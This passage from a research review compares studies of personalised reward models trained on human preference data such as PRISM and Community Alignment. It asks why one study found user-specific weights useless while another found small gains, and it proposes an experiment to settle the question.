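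The researchers then gave two language models identical instructions for six of the concepts. The two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.95 for creativity, 0.93 for formatting, 0.76 for confidence and −0.25 for repetition, so the two repetition directions pointed partly in opposite ways. Both sets of examples looked correct when the researchers read them. Directions from two halves of one model's examples had cosines of 0.85 to 0.99, so random error did not cause the differences.

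An analyst could therefore report either that people like repetition or that they dislike it, depending on which model wrote the examples. Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the model or averaging the directions from several models.

The population direction has a similar problem. Fitting it separately to two halves of a group of 941 users produced directions with a cosine of only 0.37. Yet each direction predicted the other half's choices almost as well as its own half's choices, and the two directions' scores had a correlation of 0.92. The shared preference ranked answers consistently even though its vector was unstable, so it is safer to name it from the answers it favours than from its angle to a concept.

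### Features that people can read

Movva and colleagues' method, What's In My Human Feedback, starts from the 32 sparse-autoencoder features described earlier. A version of GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and proposes a description of it. A second model uses the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the labels correlate with the feature's actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. When the researchers used principal components instead, only about five of the 32 passed.

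The regression that links these features to people's choices also allows for the difference in length between the answers. The researchers measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model gives the first answer a higher chance of winning in a pair where it won than in a pair where it lost. Guessing scores 0.5. They report results for five datasets, including LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, and HH-RLHF, a collection of judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness:

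| Dataset | 32 readable features | Full text embedding | Fine-tuned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 |

On average, the readable features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing. They did worst on HH-RLHF, where the full text embedding also fell well short of the reward model.

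Community Alignment allows a further check because annotators explained some of their choices in writing. Across 5,000 pairs, at least one of the four most active features matched the annotator's explanation 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features. The autoencoder never saw these explanations, so this is good evidence that it found qualities that people notice. But GPT-5 judged the matches, and it was told to ignore whether the person liked or disliked the quality. The test therefore shows that the features were relevant to people's choices, but not that the regression had the right sign or that people differed on them.

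An analyst could easily misread one feature in Community Alignment. Emphasising environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, even though 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question, as in advice on building a first website. The feature mostly reflected a dislike of digressions. It still divided people to some extent, since its effect varied with annotators' politics and country.

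The features also vary between datasets. PRISM's answers differ mainly in tone, style and willingness to engage with a topic, while those in Community Alignment differ more in content and values. This may be why the population direction Eldagla and colleagues fitted to PRISM did worse than an off-the-shelf reward model on Community Alignment.

### Adjusting one weight per person

To check their estimates of how much each feature divides people, Movva and colleagues split the annotators into two groups and repeated the analysis in each. The two rankings of the features by divisiveness had a correlation of 0.77, so broadly the same features divided people in both groups.

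For their personalisation experiment, the researchers used the most divisive feature, the preference for paragraphs over lists:

1. They fitted a shared model to the half of the annotators who had made the fewest annotations, each fewer than 100.
2. For each annotator in the other half, they took between 1 and 16 conversations and estimated a personal weight on the paragraph feature. All other weights stayed at their shared values.
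3. They pulled the personal weight towards the shared one, more strongly when the annotator had supplied little data.
4. They measured AUC on the annotator's remaining conversations.

The gain was small but statistically significant, and it grew with the number of conversations, reaching 1.1% with 16. When data were scarce, choosing conversations in which the feature was strong gave larger gains than choosing them at random.

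### Can both results be right?

The two experiments used the same dataset but differed in almost everything else:

| | Eldagla and colleagues | Movva and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies between users | Weights on up to 20 learned functions, usually 8 | One weight, on a chosen feature |
| Representation of the answers | Embeddings from a reward model | Sparse features of general text embeddings |
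| Who determines the shared model | The same users, or 140 others when testing new users | Annotators with fewer annotations |
| Data per person | Median of 225 pairs, or 5 to 50 for new users | 1 to 16 conversations |
| Test data | Other turns, possibly from the same conversations | Other conversations |
| Measure | Accuracy | AUC |
| Benefit of user-specific weights | None | Up to 1.1% |

The amount of data cannot explain the disagreement. A choice among four answers gives three pairs, so 16 conversations contain at least 48 pairs. Eldagla and colleagues had more than 48 pairs for most users and still found no benefit from personalisation. Their data split also favoured personalisation, because turns from one conversation could appear in both the training and the test data.

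How each method uses its data is a likelier explanation. Movva and colleagues estimated a single number for each person, the weight on the feature where people differed most, which was paragraphs. Roughly, when choices are near 50–50, one comparison gives about 0.25 units of information about a weight on a feature with variance 1, so 48 independent comparisons give 12 units and leave an error variance of about 0.08. The paragraph weight had a standard deviation of 0.42 between annotators, or a variance of 0.18, so about 68% of the variation in the estimated weights would reflect real differences between people. The figure would be 37% for the next most divisive feature, with a standard deviation of 0.22, and 6% for the least divisive, at 0.07.

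Fitting all the features at once would therefore add mostly noise. Movva and colleagues similarly write that Community Alignment has too little data per annotator to personalise many features reliably. Reward Basis Decomposition is harder still, because it must learn the directions along which people differ as well as estimate each person's weights on them. If its eight shared functions don't capture the contrast between paragraphs and lists, no amount of data from a new user can recover it.

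The choice of measure may also matter, because personal weights can raise AUC without changing accuracy. Suppose a shared model gives the first answer log-odds of 2 in one pair because it uses a list, and log-odds of 1 in another pair because it is more concrete. Dev cares little about lists, so a personal weight lowers the 2 to 0.5. Dev then picks the second answer in the first pair and the first answer in the second pair. Both models predict the first answer each time, so both have 50% accuracy. But the personal model gives the first answer higher log-odds in the pair where Dev chose it than in the pair where Dev didn't, so AUC rises from 0 to 1.

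Personal weights improve accuracy only when they change the predicted winner, and most people's tastes differ from the average more in strength than in direction. If annotators' weights are normally distributed, about 19% have the opposite preference from the average on paragraphs, but only about 4% do on concrete suggestions.

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) gives an extreme example of a real difference between people that accuracy cannot detect. Some PRISM participants gave higher ratings than others or used more of the scale. Adjusting for each person's habits reduced the error in predicting ratings by 8.58%, but accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both before and after. Raj proves that accuracy cannot change in this case, because shifting all of a person's scores or stretching them by a positive factor never changes which of two answers scores higher. These habits are not differences in taste, but they show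 that people can differ even when adjusting for their differences does not improve accuracy.

But the measure probably isn't the whole explanation. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a rise of 0.011 in AUC corresponds to about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues tested their model on about 9,000 pairs. If the user terms changed one prediction in 20, the standard error of the change in accuracy would be about a quarter of a point, or somewhat more because pairs from the same person are related, so a gain of 0.8 points would probably have shown up.

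The positive result could also reflect a difference between groups rather than individuals, because Movva and colleagues fitted the shared model to one group of annotators and personalised it for another. If people who annotate a great deal have a different average preference, perhaps because lists are quicker to read, each personal weight would move towards that group's average. Predictions would then improve even if everyone in the group had identical tastes. The estimated spread between annotators suggests that some of the gain is personal, but the experiment does not separate this from the group effect. Eldagla and colleagues avoid the problem in their main test by fitting the population average to the same users.

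Movva and colleagues also used the same dataset, Community Alignment, to choose the most divisive feature and to test it. This probably had little effect, since the paragraph feature was much more divisive than the others, but choosing the feature using data from a separate set of annotators would remove the doubt.

### Asking the same people again

PRISM-X tested personalised models with the people they were personalised for. Kirk and colleagues used the original PRISM ratings to train one model on everyone's preferences and another that also learned a vector for each user. The 530 participants who returned two years later compared these models with the untuned model and with one that received a written profile of the user. They did not know which model was which.

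| Model | Chosen as the best first answer |
|---|---|
| Tuned with a vector for each user | 31.8% |
| Tuned on pooled preferences | 28.5% |
| Untuned | 22.0% |
| Given a written profile | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit of tuning came from pooled preferences. The difference between the personalised and pooled models was borderline significant (p = 0.054 after correction for multiple tests), and it was not significant when participants ranked the models after full conversations. On a 0–100 scale, participants rated the personalised model 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, and the pooled one 4.3 points higher than the untuned one. People strongly favoured longer answers, but the two tuned models wrote first answers of about the same length, so length does not explain the gap between them.

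These results fit a small individual effect better than a large one. They can't confirm that the effect is personal, because no participant tried a model with somebody else's vector. The user vectors may have improved the model in ways that weren't specific to each user.

Simulated users could not have answered this question. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and asked it to rank the same four conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, and overall it ranked the pooled model above the personalised one, the opposite of the participants' ranking.

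### A test that would decide

The simplest way to resolve the conflict is to run both methods on the same annotators and held-out conversations. Researchers would use one group of frequent annotators to fit the shared model and identify the most divisive features. For each person in a second group, they would predict choices with four sets of weights: the first group's average, the second group's average, the person's own, and those of another person in the second group who answered similar prompts. They would report accuracy, AUC and the average log-probability of the choices.

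If a person's own weight on paragraphs predicts their choices better than both the second group's average and the other person's weight, Community Alignment contains a real individual difference that Reward Basis Decomposition missed. If the second group's average predicts them just as well, the earlier gain came from a difference between frequent and infrequent annotators.

The researchers should also test the method on a simulated difference of realistic size. They could keep the real answers and simulate choices in which only the weight on paragraphs varies between users, with the standard deviation of 0.42 that Movva and colleagues estimated. If Reward Basis Decomposition failed to detect this difference, its null result on the real choices would not be evidence about differences of that size. If it detected the difference in the simulated choices but not in the real ones, the positive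 result would need another explanation.

A new dataset could make the test more sensitive by recording how strongly people prefer their chosen answer. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on pairs where someone had called one answer "much better", because "slightly better" judgements were too inconsistent. Some annotators could also compare the same text set out as paragraphs and as a list, in random order and on two occasions. Their choices would show directly how much people differ in their preference for lists or paragraphs, and how much of that difference lasts.
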